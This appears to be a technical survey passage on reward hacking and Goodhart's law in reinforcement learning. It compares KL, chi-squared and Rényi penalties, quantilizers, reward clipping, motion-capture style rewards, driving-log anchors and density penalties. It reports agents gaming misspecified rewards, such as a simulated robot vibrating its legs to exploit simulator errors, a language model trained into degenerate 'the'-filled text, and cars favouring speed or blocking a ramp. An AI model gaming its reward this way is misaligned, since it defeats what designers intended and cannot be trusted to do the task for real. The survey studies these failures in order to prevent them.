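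A cap on the density ratio still bounds the average error at $a = 1.5$. If no state may be more than 10 times as common as under the reference, the worst policy allowed spends all its time in the tenth of states with the largest errors. Those errors start at $10^{2/3} \approx 4.6$ and average 13.9, which is large compared with the average of 3 under the reference, but no policy within the cap can have a higher average.

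### When KL is enough

With a light-tailed error, the agent can't raise the average error by a fixed amount with an arbitrarily small KL divergence by favoring rarer, more extreme events. For example, if the error $X$ satisfies $P(X>x) = e^{-x}$, any policy that raises its average by 1 has a KL divergence of at least about 0.31 nats.

Theorem 4 goes further and says when the true reward improves. It assumes that the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent and that the true reward has no upper limit. As the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ falls toward zero, the true reward of the best policy then grows without limit. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference probability of each outcome by

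$$e^{R_{\text{proxy}}/\lambda} = e^{R_{\text{true}}/\lambda}\,e^{X/\lambda}$$

Because the two exponential factors are independent, the policy improves the true reward just as it would without the error. This requires both exponentials to have finite averages, which always holds for normal distributions but not for every light-tailed one. If the true reward and the error are both normal, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, then 80% of the gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward.

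Independence is a strong assumption. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop it for jointly normal rewards, treating optimization as keeping only outcomes whose proxy reward exceeds a high level $m$. With variances $v_{\text{true}}$ and $v_X$ and covariance $c$, the average true reward of those outcomes is about

$$\frac{v_{\text{true}} + c}{v_{\text{true}} + v_X + 2c}\;m$$

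The numerator is the covariance between the proxy and the true reward. So if the two rewards are jointly normal, the true reward keeps rising as long as it correlates positively with the proxy under the reference policy, which is the condition Laidlaw and colleagues require.

Other kinds of dependence can break this even when every tail is light. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is standard normal. When it lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4; otherwise there is no error. The proxy is unbiased at every level of true reward, but its highest values come almost entirely from the noisy middle. However high the proxy climbs, the average true reward never gets past about 1. (The paper gives the limit as zero, but a true reward near the top of the noisy band makes a high proxy more likely, so the limit is 1.)

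If the error is heavy-tailed and depends on the true reward, optimizing the proxy can be harmful rather than just useless. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the useless case weak and the harmful case strong, and they also prove that the tail of the error is decisive. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a strong case in which the true reward is never negative and averages 1, and large errors occur mainly where the true reward is small. With an error tail of $x^{-3}$, outcomes whose proxy reward exceeds 100 have an average true reward of about a millionth. A physics exploit that sends a robot flying across the map plausibly resembles this case, since the robot does no useful walking.

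### Evidence on tails and training

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two *reward models*, networks that learn from human judgments to score a language model's responses. They scored 30,000 random strings with each reward model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 strings generated by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. The scores for one set of random strings were ambiguous, but the same reward model's scores looked light-tailed on the chat model's output, which is the more realistic reference. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and a light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it.

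Kwa and colleagues then trained a one-billion-parameter language model on a learned reward plus a deliberately heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the penalty during training to keep the KL near 0.5. Partway through, the text was still reasonable, with a few extra "the"s. Later it consisted largely of "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion. They caution that the result depends on the training settings and that clipping the reward would have prevented it.

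A simpler experiment, with no training, drew up to 65,536 outcomes with independent true rewards and errors and kept the one with the highest proxy reward. With normal errors, the true reward always rose with more draws. With lognormal and Student-t errors, it rose at first and then fell, usually after between a hundred and a thousand draws, so heavy-tailed errors can look harmless under light optimization.

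The theorems show that bad policies exist but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, the proxy reward and the KL are both more likely to keep growing, and the true reward may grow with them. They are more worried about training that holds the KL to a fixed target. The agent can then raise the proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and stay at the target by exploiting less often or letting the quality of its ordinary behavior slip. Once the exploits supply most of the proxy reward, a drop in quality reduces that reward less.

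The assumption that errors are independent of the true reward may also fail. In earlier experiments, Gao and colleagues found that true reward fell under heavy optimization of learned rewards, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seem light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true reward. Light-tailed errors therefore rule out one failure but don't make a KL penalty safe in general.

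### Matching the divergence to the tail

The power-law example follows from Hölder's inequality, which generalizes the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality behind the chi-squared guarantee. With $L$ for the density ratio and any $k > 1$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|X| \;\le\; \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[L^k]\big)^{1/k}\;\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}|X|^{k/(k-1)}\big)^{(k-1)/k}$$

Ohnishi and Honorio (2020), in *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, state this rule for a whole family of divergences. The first factor measures how far the policy has moved and the second how large the errors are under the reference. The *Rényi divergence* of order $k$ is the first factor on a logarithmic scale:

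$$D_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[L^k]$$

The Rényi divergence of order $k$ approaches KL as $k$ approaches 1, equals $\ln(1+\chi^2)$ at $k = 2$, and approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio as $k$ goes to infinity. Limiting this divergence limits the average error $X$ whenever the average of $|X|^{k/(k-1)}$ is finite.

| Penalty | What must be finite under the reference | Power laws $x^{-a}$ it controls |
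|---|---|---|
| KL | An exponential moment (a light tail) | None |
| Rényi, order 1.5 | Third moment | $a > 3$ |
| Chi-squared (order 2) | Variance | $a > 2$ |
| Rényi, order 4 | Moment of order 4/3 | $a > 4/3$ |
| Cap on the density ratio | Mean | $a > 1$ |

For the error with $a = 1.5$, the Rényi divergence of order 4 rises from 0.15 at a threshold of 1,000 to 0.87 at a million, while KL and chi-squared both shrink. With the Rényi divergence, the agent therefore no longer reduces its penalty by going to rarer states. If $a$ is 1 or less, no penalty in the table helps, because the error already has an infinite average under the reference.

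When the error has finite variance, a policy that raises the average error by some number of standard deviations has a chi-squared divergence of at least the square of that number. With $a = 3$ the variance is 0.75, so raising the average error by 1 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 1.33. In statistical learning theory, *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) also replaces KL with chi-squared, giving a bound for heavy-tailed losses that requires only finite variance.

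### Ratio caps and quantilizers

The idea of capping the density ratio predates most of this work. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* as a safer alternative to an agent that maximizes its objective. A quantilizer ranks the actions of a trusted distribution by the objective and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so $q = 0.1$ caps the density ratio at 10. The worst policy in the power-law example is such a quantilizer, but it ranks by the error instead of the objective.

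MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes Taylor's guarantee. If the trusted distribution has some expected cost that the objective leaves out, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% incurs at most 10 times that cost, and one that picks from the top 1% at most 100 times. Among strategies that keep the cost this low, quantilizing is optimal for the objective. But the guarantee depends heavily on the trusted distribution, and quantilizers do poorly when they choose repeatedly. If each of five successive choices can be up to 10 times as likely as under the trusted distribution, the whole sequence can be up to 100,000 times as likely. Capping the occupancy measure avoids this compounding because it limits each state's total share of time.

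Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee depends on the unwritten part of the designer's wishes only subtracting from the written reward. If this holds and the demonstrations lose at most an amount $d$ to the unwritten part on average, the quantilizer loses at most $d/q$. The guarantee disappears if the unwritten part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, because the demonstrations may then average zero through huge gains offsetting huge losses, and the quantilizer may select only the losses. Of the strategies Carey considers, only copying the demonstrations unchanged retains a guarantee in this case. The Hölder bound avoids the problem with a stronger assumption, which limits the average size of the error regardless of its sign.

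Carey also tested quantilizers on short hand-written rewards in three simulated tasks. A car that should drive over a hill was rewarded for being far to the right, and a one-legged hopper was rewarded for leaning forward. A pinball player was rewarded with the game's score, although the designer did not want it to trap the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited all three rewards and got less true reward than quantilizers that imitated the top-scoring human demonstrations. Compared with plain imitation, the hopper did substantially better when it imitated the top 1% of demonstrations, but quantilizing made the car and pinball players somewhat worse. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball. These quantilizers were neural networks trained on samples, so they only approximated the policy in the theorem.

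### Rényi penalties in practice

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, work out the best policy under a limit on the Rényi divergence. It ignores every response whose reward is below some threshold $t$ and multiplies the reference probability of the others by a factor proportional to

$$(R_{\text{proxy}} - t)^{1/(k-1)}$$

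Under a KL limit, the optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, so the factor becomes huge at extreme rewards. Under a Rényi limit of order 2, the factor is linear in the reward, and at higher orders it flattens. As the order approaches infinity, every response above a reward threshold gets the same factor, as in a quantilizer.

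Their main theorem limits how far the proxy reward can rise at a given Rényi divergence. It covers tails that shrink like $e^{-x^\theta}$ for some positive $\theta$. Such tails are heavy when $\theta$ is below 1 but still lighter than any power law, and all their moments are finite, so any order above 1 is enough. For power laws, the designer has to use Hölder's inequality instead and choose the order to suit the tail. The theorem rules out runaway exploitation, but it bounds only the proxy reward, so the true reward may still fall.

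Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model against a learned reward, made heavy-tailed by raising its magnitude to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. They approximated the true reward with a stronger reward model that they did not use in training. With a KL penalty, the score from the stronger model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it generally rose and leveled off. They saw the same pattern when they added heavy-tailed noise instead, and when they trained a policy to find nonsense strings that a reward model scores highly.

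The comparison somewhat favors the Rényi penalties because Zhang and colleagues used the same penalty coefficient throughout. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so a higher order also means a stronger penalty. A KL penalty with a larger coefficient might have produced some of the same improvement.

Stronger penalties can limit improvement, a problem that *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) tries to reduce. Its method requires no training. It generates many responses to a prompt, scores them, estimates the shape of the upper tail from the top scores, and picks a response using a divergence between KL and chi-squared. On mathematics, multiple-choice and preference tests with up to 1,024 responses per prompt, the KL-based rule eventually chose worse responses as the number of samples grew. The chi-squared rule was stable but stopped improving early. The adaptive rule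 reached higher true reward than chi-squared without the later decline seen with KL. However, the paper scales all rewards to between 0 and 1, so "heavy tail" here means that many responses score close to the maximum, not that a few have enormous scores. The results support adapting the penalty to the distribution of rewards, but they don't show whether doing so protects against unbounded errors.

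Both groups tested learned rewards for language models, where each response is a single action. Neither tested a penalty on the states an agent visits over time while optimizing a hand-written reward.

### Removing the tail from a hand-written reward

A designer who writes the reward by hand can read the formula to see which terms have no upper limit, whereas finding the tail of a learned reward model requires sampling and searching. Common examples of unbounded terms are counts, money and speed. The blog version of *Catastrophic Goodhart* lists reasons to expect heavy tails in such quantities: wealth roughly follows a power law, financial returns often have tails so heavy that standard models give them infinite variance, and agents that exploit a physics simulator often reach values thousands of times the normal ones. By contrast, the freeway-exit formula in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement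 Learning* has no upper tail to exploit. Its value can never exceed the desired speed, because driving faster than that lowers the reward.

The designer can give any other term the same property by clipping it, which means replacing every value above a chosen level with that level. Suppose the designer clips the power-law error with $a = 1.5$ at 10. To gain 1 by moving time to states above that level, a policy then has to move about 13% of its time, at a KL of about 0.14 nats. Moving that time to states above a million instead gains no more and raises the KL to 2.3 nats. Before clipping, a policy could gain 1 from those states at a KL of two millionths of a nat. Clipping also makes the reward's variance finite again, so the reward's correlation with a true reward of finite variance is well defined.

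Clipping each reward term before adding the terms together prevents one huge term from hiding a penalty. If only the sum is clipped, at 10, and the speed term is 1,000, subtracting 50 for a collision changes nothing. Limiting a policy's average reward, instead of the reward at each step, makes matters worse. Kwa and colleagues show that the agent then has little more to gain from reward and does best by shrinking its KL divergence toward zero, which leaves it with rare extreme exploits and no improvement in true reward.

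Clipping can also discard information the designer cares about. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. With clipped rewards, the agent has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. Because these extreme values are part of the true reward, a cap or a high-order Rényi penalty is a better choice than clipping.

A clipped reward can still be wrong at ordinary values. In the invented highway merge, traffic moves at 28 m/s when the ramp is blocked and 25 m/s when the ramp flows freely, so no clipping level would remove the incentive to block the ramp without removing most of the incentive to keep traffic moving. Carey's car and hopper exploited a position on a short track and an angle of lean, both of which are bounded.

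## Short task rewards combined with motion and driving data

Researchers who train simulated characters, legged robots and self-driving cars often combine a short task reward with a term that rewards resembling recorded behavior. Most of them want natural movement and aren't trying to prevent reward hacking, but the problem is much the same. A one-line reward for speed or for reaching a destination leaves out most of what the designer wants, and the recordings can supply some of what is missing.

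### Adversarial Motion Priors

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, introduced Adversarial Motion Priors, the method that much later work on simulated characters builds on. A task reward covers what the character should do, such as moving in a given direction at a given speed. A style reward covers how it moves. The agent trains on a weighted sum:

$$r = w_{\text{task}}\, r_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{style}}\, r_{\text{style}}$$

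Peng and colleagues set both weights to 0.5 for every task.

The style reward comes from a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell the character's motion from motion-capture clips. It looks at pairs of successive states, because the clips record how a body moved but not the actions that moved it. Its inputs are the velocity of the pelvis, the rotation and velocity of each joint, and the positions of the hands and feet. It receives no information about the task. Training pushes its output $D$ toward 1 on the clips and −1 on the character's own motion, and the style reward is

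$$r_{\text{style}} = \max\big[0,\ 1 - 0.25\,(D-1)^2\big]$$

The discriminator and the policy train together, so the reward changes as the character improves.

Peng and colleagues point out that this way of training a discriminator is linked to the chi-squared divergence, which is also the basis of Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee. The guarantee doesn't carry over, however, because the style reward limits how much the character can lose by leaving the clips. Let $L$ be the density ratio between the character's motion and the clips. With a perfectly trained discriminator, the style reward works out to

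$$r_{\text{style}} = 1 - \Big(\frac{L}{1+L}\Big)^2$$

The style reward is 0.75 where the character matches the clips and approaches zero for motions the clips never show. At a weight of 0.5, a step completely outside the clips therefore earns only 0.375 less than a step that matches them. In the invented highway merge, making the blocked ramp ten times rarer raised the chi-squared divergence about tenfold, but it would lower this style reward by only 0.04. A large enough task reward can still lead the character to move in ways the clips don't show.

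### How much the clips have to cover

In one task, the character had to move in a chosen direction at a target speed between 1 and 5 m/s. With 434 seconds of mixed walking, jogging and running clips, it earned 90% of the maximum task reward. It walked at low speeds, jogged at about 2.5 m/s and ran at about 4.5 m/s, although the reward had no term for gait. It earned 46% with walking clips alone, never reaching the higher speeds, and 63% with running clips alone, when it couldn't match the lower speeds.

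A single 18-second clip of a shambling zombie was enough to reach 94%, but the target speed in that test was always 1 m/s. The total length of the recordings mattered less than whether the clips suited the speeds the task required. Whether the walking-only result counts as a failure depends on the designer, since it would suit someone who wanted a character that always walks.

The clips didn't have to show the whole task. When the task was to walk up to a target and hit it, some clips showed only walking and others only punching, and the character learned to walk and then punch. The discriminator scores one short transition at a time, so it allows new sequences of familiar movements but offers little protection against a bad plan made up of natural ones. If the task reward favored hitting the wrong target, a natural-looking punch would still earn the style reward.

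The choice of inputs matters too. When Peng and colleagues removed velocities from the inputs, a character that was supposed to imitate a roll tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground instead. Even with all the inputs, the character sometimes learned a poor substitute for a difficult movement, such as shuffling forward instead of doing a front flip, which avoided falling.

### A robot dog without the hand-tuned terms

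Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a four-legged robot in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*. The task reward had one term for matching a commanded velocity and another for matching a commanded rate of turning. Trained on this reward alone, the simulated robot moved by vibrating its legs violently against the ground, which exploited inaccuracies in the simulator. It matched the commanded speeds very well, but the motion could have damaged a real robot.

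Engineers usually deal with this by adding terms to the reward. The reward that Escontrela and colleagues used for comparison had 13 terms, including penalties for bouncing, tilting, high torques, jerky changes of action, collisions and hard footfalls, and a bonus for long steps. Their weights ranged from 10 down to 0.00000025.

Escontrela and colleagues replaced all 13 terms with a style reward learned from 4.5 seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning in place. They first adapted the dog's movements to the robot's body. They weighted the style reward at 0.65 and the task reward at 0.35. The table gives the cost of transport in simulation. This is the mechanical power divided by the product of the robot's weight and speed.

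| Commanded speed (m/s) | Task reward only | Task reward plus 13 terms | Task reward plus dog clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 14.03 | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| 0.8 | 8.00 | 1.37 | 0.93 |
| 1.2 | 6.05 | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| 1.6 | 5.18 | 1.41 | 1.12 |

The policy trained with dog motion clips had no explicit reward for saving energy, but it used 21% to 32% less energy than the policy trained with hand-tuned reward terms. Escontrela and colleagues attribute this to the efficient gaits that dogs have evolved. When the commanded speed jumped from 1 to 2 m/s, the real robot switched from a pace to a canter, much as an animal would. The comparison covers only one hand-tuned reward, and different weights might have reduced energy use.

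The policy also followed commands for speeds that the clips didn't contain, so the recordings don't have to match the task exactly. But it ran 4% to 10% slower than commanded at all four speeds, while the policy trained on the task reward alone was never off by more than 5%. One would expect a term that pulls the policy toward recorded motion to reduce task reward somewhat.

### Frozen models in place of the discriminator

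Discriminators are still in use. *DAMP* (2026) trains a walking humanoid with one and adjusts the balance between task and style rewards during training. But several recent methods have dropped the discriminator, for different reasons.

In *SMP*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object mainly to retraining the discriminator. The designer must train a new one alongside the policy for every task, and so must keep the original clips indefinitely. Mu and Zhang's team instead train a diffusion model on the clips once and freeze it. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from data. To score a piece of the character's motion, the method adds a known amount of noise and has the model predict that noise. When the motion resembles the clips, the prediction error is small and the style reward is high.

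The noise also helps when the character's motion is far from the clips, as it usually is early in training. A model trained only on clean clips gives unreliable estimates where it has no data. Enough noise spreads the clips over the whole space of motions, so the model learns something about every region. Mu and colleagues report motion about as good as that of the best adversarial methods. They also adapted one model to 100 styles without retraining it.

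*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) uses a similar idea. It learns a score for the expert's motion at several noise levels and switches gradually between them as the policy improves. Its results were comparable to those of Adversarial Motion Priors on several measures, and it avoids the difficulty of training two networks against each other. *HuMBLE* (2026) describes this kind of training as sensitive to the scale of the rewards, the design of the discriminator and the training settings.

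Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* that when the character's motion and the clips barely overlap, a discriminator can separate them easily, and its output may give the policy little indication of how to improve. Their reward is based on paths that lead from the character's current motion to the clips, and they refit it after every batch of experience. A simulated humanoid learned to walk at 0.73 m/s when its episodes began in poses from the clips, but at 0.34 m/s when they began in a fixed standing pose. The experiment used no task reward, and each figure comes from a single training run.

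Coverage is still a problem when the model is frozen. Mo, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* that both kinds of style reward treat all clips alike, whatever the character is trying to do. If most clips show walking, the character tends to walk even when the target is far away and it should run. Their method gives more weight to clips that resemble what has recently worked well in a similar situation. This raised the task reward on five tasks with either kind of style reward, although the gains were generally smaller with the frozen model.

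The task reward now influences which clips count as typical, which is a drawback if the designer distrusts that reward. A flawed reward could give more weight to clips that score well on it. The damage is limited because the method can only reweight clips already in the collection and keeps the weights within a fixed range.

### A safety reward for driving

In driving, the hand-written part is often a short list of things to avoid. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used two terms:

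$$R = \min(d_{\text{car}} - 1,\ 0) + \text{clip}(-1 - d_{\text{edge}},\ -2,\ 0)$$

Here $d_{\text{car}}$ is the distance in meters to the nearest other vehicle, and $d_{\text{edge}}$ is the distance to the road edge, which is negative while the car is on the road. The reward is zero as long as the car stays at least a meter from both. It has no terms for lanes, traffic lights or progress.

The rest was to come from more than 100,000 miles of logged driving in San Francisco. Lu and colleagues added a term for the probability that the policy gives to the logged actions:

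$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{logs}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

They tested policies on ten-second scenes in which the other road users repeated their logged movements. A scene counted as a failure if it had at least one collision or departure from the road. Every policy in the table was trained on the hardest tenth of the scenes.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
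|---|---|---|---|
| Copying logged actions | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Safety reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Safety reward plus logged actions | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The policy trained with only the safety reward covered 71% of the distance, with more swerving and abrupt acceleration. Adding the driving logs recovered much of the lost distance. On the hardest scenes, training with both led to 38% fewer failures than the next best method. Across all scenes, however, adversarial imitation failed slightly less often and covered more distance, so the hand-written reward helped mainly where the logs had few examples.

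Lu and colleagues also examined 40 failures of the combined policy and 40 of the adversarial one. Seven of the combined policy's failures came from straying into a wrong lane or merging badly, compared with none of the adversarial policy's. The combined policy learned about lanes only through imitation, and the reward gave it no incentive to stay in them when the two objectives conflicted.

This objective treats unfamiliar states in the opposite way from a penalty on departure. Its imitation term applies only to logged states, so elsewhere the policy relies mainly on the reward, as Lu and colleagues intended. That is reasonable for their reward because hitting another car is bad in any situation. It would be a poor choice for the average-speed reward from the highway merge. The imitation term would discourage a car from stopping on the ramp, but once it had stopped, the logs would contain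 no blocked ramp to compare it with, and the speed reward would favor staying there.

### Self-play with a human reference

In self-play, copies of one policy control all the cars in a simulation, and the policy learns from their driving. It can gain decades of experience this way, but may learn habits that work only among its own copies. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) note that an agent rewarded for reaching its destination safely may do so in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. An earlier system, GIGAFLOW, needed nine separately tuned reward terms to produce natural driving.

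Cornelisse and colleagues limited the reward to +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They trained a network to copy a small amount of human driving, froze it, and penalized the self-play policy for choosing actions differently from that network. Training covered about 63 years of simulated driving. They then tested the policy among cars that replayed logged human trajectories.

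| Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal with no collision or road departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Thirty minutes of data reduced at-fault collisions by two thirds. A leading imitation model trained on 52 days of driving had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%. The remaining collisions were also milder, as the share with a change in speed above 15 mph fell from 23% to 2%. But the anchored policies left the road about twice as often as the policy trained without human data. The overall success rate hardly changed with 30 minutes of data and fell with ten minutes.

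The clearest change was that the cars took longer to reach their goals, 64 steps on average with human data compared with 38 without it. Discounting makes a goal worth more the sooner the car reaches it, so the short reward favored speed even though the designers hadn't intended it to, and the human data partly corrected for this.

A benchmark from the self-driving company Waymo measures realism by comparing simulated driving with logged driving. Realism on this benchmark rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and didn't improve with more. The imitation model scored 0.755 despite its higher collision rate.

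Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, used a much larger reference, a traffic model pretrained on Waymo's driving data. Their anchored policy scored 0.741 for realism, compared with 0.710 for self-play without an anchor and 0.766 for the best imitation model. It had fewer collisions and road departures than the imitation models. Realism rose slightly when they removed the reward for reaching the goal. The hand-written reward then only penalized collisions and road departures, and the rest of the policy's behavior, including its tendency to drive somewhere, came from the reference model.

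Chang and colleagues tried two ways of using the reference. Rewarding the policy for actions that were likely under the reference did not help. Realism went from 0.70 with the task reward alone to 0.69, because the policy favored the most probable actions and lost the variety of human driving. Penalizing the KL divergence between the policy's action distribution and the reference's raised realism to 0.73. The realism score has flaws, however. They found that a car received a lower score for driving safely straight ahead where the logged driver had turned into a parking lot. Policies that reproduced collisions caused by sensor noise in the logs could also score higher.

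### Anchors on actions

The motion methods compare states, or short sequences of them. All three driving methods compare actions, so they can have the problem that Laidlaw and colleagues identified, in which small differences in actions add up to large differences in states. The results of Cornelisse and colleagues show some sign of this. Their anchored cars were still an average of 5.6 m ahead of or behind the logged car along the road, down from 13.3 m. Some of that gap is harmless, since two human drivers wouldn't be in exactly the same place either.

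Cornelisse and Chang apply the penalty in the states that the policy visits, whereas Lu and colleagues use only logged states. Applying it in visited states should limit drift. If a car has wandered to the edge of its lane, a good reference will steer back, and the penalty will push the policy to do the same. But this works only if the reference has learned what people do there. Chang and colleagues count on their large model to generalize beyond the recorded trajectories. Cornelisse and colleagues' network, trained on 30 minutes of driving, has seen few such situations, and they acknowledge that they don't know how sensitive their results are to its quality.

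The direction of the KL divergence also matters. Chang and colleagues average over the policy's actions, which very heavily penalizes actions that the reference almost never takes, while Cornelisse and colleagues average over the reference's actions. Suppose a policy copies the reference 90% of the time and otherwise does something that no human driver would do. The first penalty would be infinite if the reference gave that action zero probability, while the second would be only −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The second penalty mainly keeps the policy from abandoning human habits and does much less to prevent occasional strange actions.

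Rare situations remain difficult for anchored policies. On the 200 hardest interactive scenes, the at-fault collision rate of Cornelisse and colleagues' policies rose from 0.7% to between 2.1% and 2.8%. The policies still did better on these scenes than the imitation model and self-play without human data. Some of the collisions were almost impossible to avoid because a replayed car cut abruptly into the lane.

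## Density models and how a policy can game them

A designer can fit a model to the reference states once, freeze it, and use it to score every state the policy visits, instead of retraining a discriminator alongside the policy. Most such models estimate a *density*. When a state consists of numbers such as speeds and positions, its density is the probability per unit of volume around it.

The most direct penalty is the negative log density, $-\log p_{\text{ref}}(s)$, which grows as states get rarer. Some methods apply no penalty until the log density falls below a threshold $\tau$. Others use the distance from a state to the nearest recorded states instead of a density. Unlike a density ratio, none of these penalties depends on how often the trained policy visits the state.

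### A threshold and a distance in practice

Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, use a density threshold. Their agent learns from a fixed set of records. It first fits a simulator to the records and then practices in it, and the penalty discourages it from wandering to places where the simulator has no data. For a simulated next state $s'$ and action $a$, the reward becomes

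$$\tilde r = \hat r - \lambda \tanh\big(\max[\tau - \log p(s',a),\ 0]\big)$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the level that 99% of held-out records exceed. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a state 3 nats below the threshold already receives a penalty of 0.995λ, and the penalty never exceeds λ. A large enough task reward can therefore outweigh the penalty in any state, as it can with the style reward in Adversarial Motion Priors.

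Tumay and colleagues tested five kinds of density model on simulated robots, after deleting about a quarter of the data. Scores are scaled so that random behavior gets 0 and an expert gets 100. On a running robot, the best density penalty raised a basic method's score from 63.7 to 89.9. On a one-legged hopper, it raised a stronger method's score from 95.2 to 113.0, although without the penalty, that method's scores had a standard deviation of 24.5 over three runs. With the basic method, the hopper and a two-legged walker stayed below 15 with every density model.

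These tests score the policy on the same reward it trains on, so they show protection against errors in the simulator, not errors in the reward. A medical test using records of 379 patients with mechanical heart pumps comes closer to the designer's problem, because its hand-written reward is incomplete. The reward subtracts points for abnormal blood pressure, heart rate and pulse strength, but clinicians also want to wean patients off the pump, which the reward leaves out. One density variant had the highest average weaning score of all the methods tested. But the method with the highest reward largely neglected weaning, even though it also restricts the policy to well-covered data, so staying near the data doesn't guarantee that a policy will pursue a goal the reward omits. All these policies ran on simulated patients.

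*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) treats each record as a point whose coordinates are the state and the action, and scores it by its average distance to its 10 nearest neighbors. The 30% of records with the smallest distances incur no penalty, and for the rest the penalty grows with distance. The argument is that a smooth function can't change much over a short distance. If the value estimates are accurate at the records, their error elsewhere is at most proportional to the distance, and subtracting that much gives a safe lower estimate.

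On hopper data of mixed quality, the penalty raised the average score from 80.1 to 98.9 and cut the standard deviation across five runs from 21.8 to 5.3. It made little difference for two other robots. In records of sepsis treatment, the penalty raised the policy's agreement with clinicians at the end of treatment from 75% to 86% but lowered overall agreement from 69% to 64%. Neither figure measures whether patients would do better.

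Wanjari computes all the penalties before training, and only for recorded states and actions, because the underlying algorithm never evaluates anything else. This makes the policy less inclined to copy isolated records, but the method never measures how far a new state is from the data, which a designer worried about a blocked on-ramp would want to know.

### Why the penalty has to look ahead

An action that is common in the data can lead to a state where every available action is rare. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, give an example on a line of numbered positions. In one version, the recorded agent starts at 0 and walks ten steps left or ten steps right, equally often. It stays put if it reaches the left end, and takes one of a thousand equally likely actions if it reaches the right end. Each step of the walk therefore makes up 1/22 of the data, while each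 action at the right end makes up 1/22,000.

Suppose the reward favors moving right, and a planner looks ten steps ahead and rejects any plan containing an action rarer than 1/22. The first ten steps to the right all satisfy this rule, so the planner goes right. From there, the data contain only more steps to the right, and the planner ends up in a state where every action is rare. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the same construction works for any length.

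Kang and colleagues replace the density with the least familiar moment on the most familiar route onward:

$$G(s_0,a_0) = \min_{a_1,a_2,\dots}\ \max_{t \ge 0}\ \big[-\log p(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

They compute $G$ by repeating an update much like the one in ordinary reinforcement learning, with a maximum in place of a sum:

$$G(s,a) \leftarrow \max\big\{-\log p(s,a),\ \min_{a'} G(s',a')\big\}$$

If $G$ is below a limit now, some next action keeps it below that limit, and the same is true at every step after that. In the example, the first step right has a high $G$ and the first step left does not. The guarantee is weaker in practice because $G$ and the density are estimates.

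A penalty inside the reward already discourages actions that lead to atypical states later, to some extent, because training adds up future penalties along with future rewards. But in a sum, enough reward before or after a short visit to very atypical states can outweigh the penalty for it. A limit on $G$ rules out such a visit regardless of the reward.

In tests on a hopper, a lunar lander and simulated glucose control, planning with a limit on $G$ earned more reward than planning with a limit on the density, a limit on ensemble disagreement, or no limit. Each constrained method used its best threshold. With a loose limit the hopper fell over, with a moderate one it hopped to its target, and with a strict one it stood still, staying in high-density states but making no progress.

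### Typical is not the same as most probable

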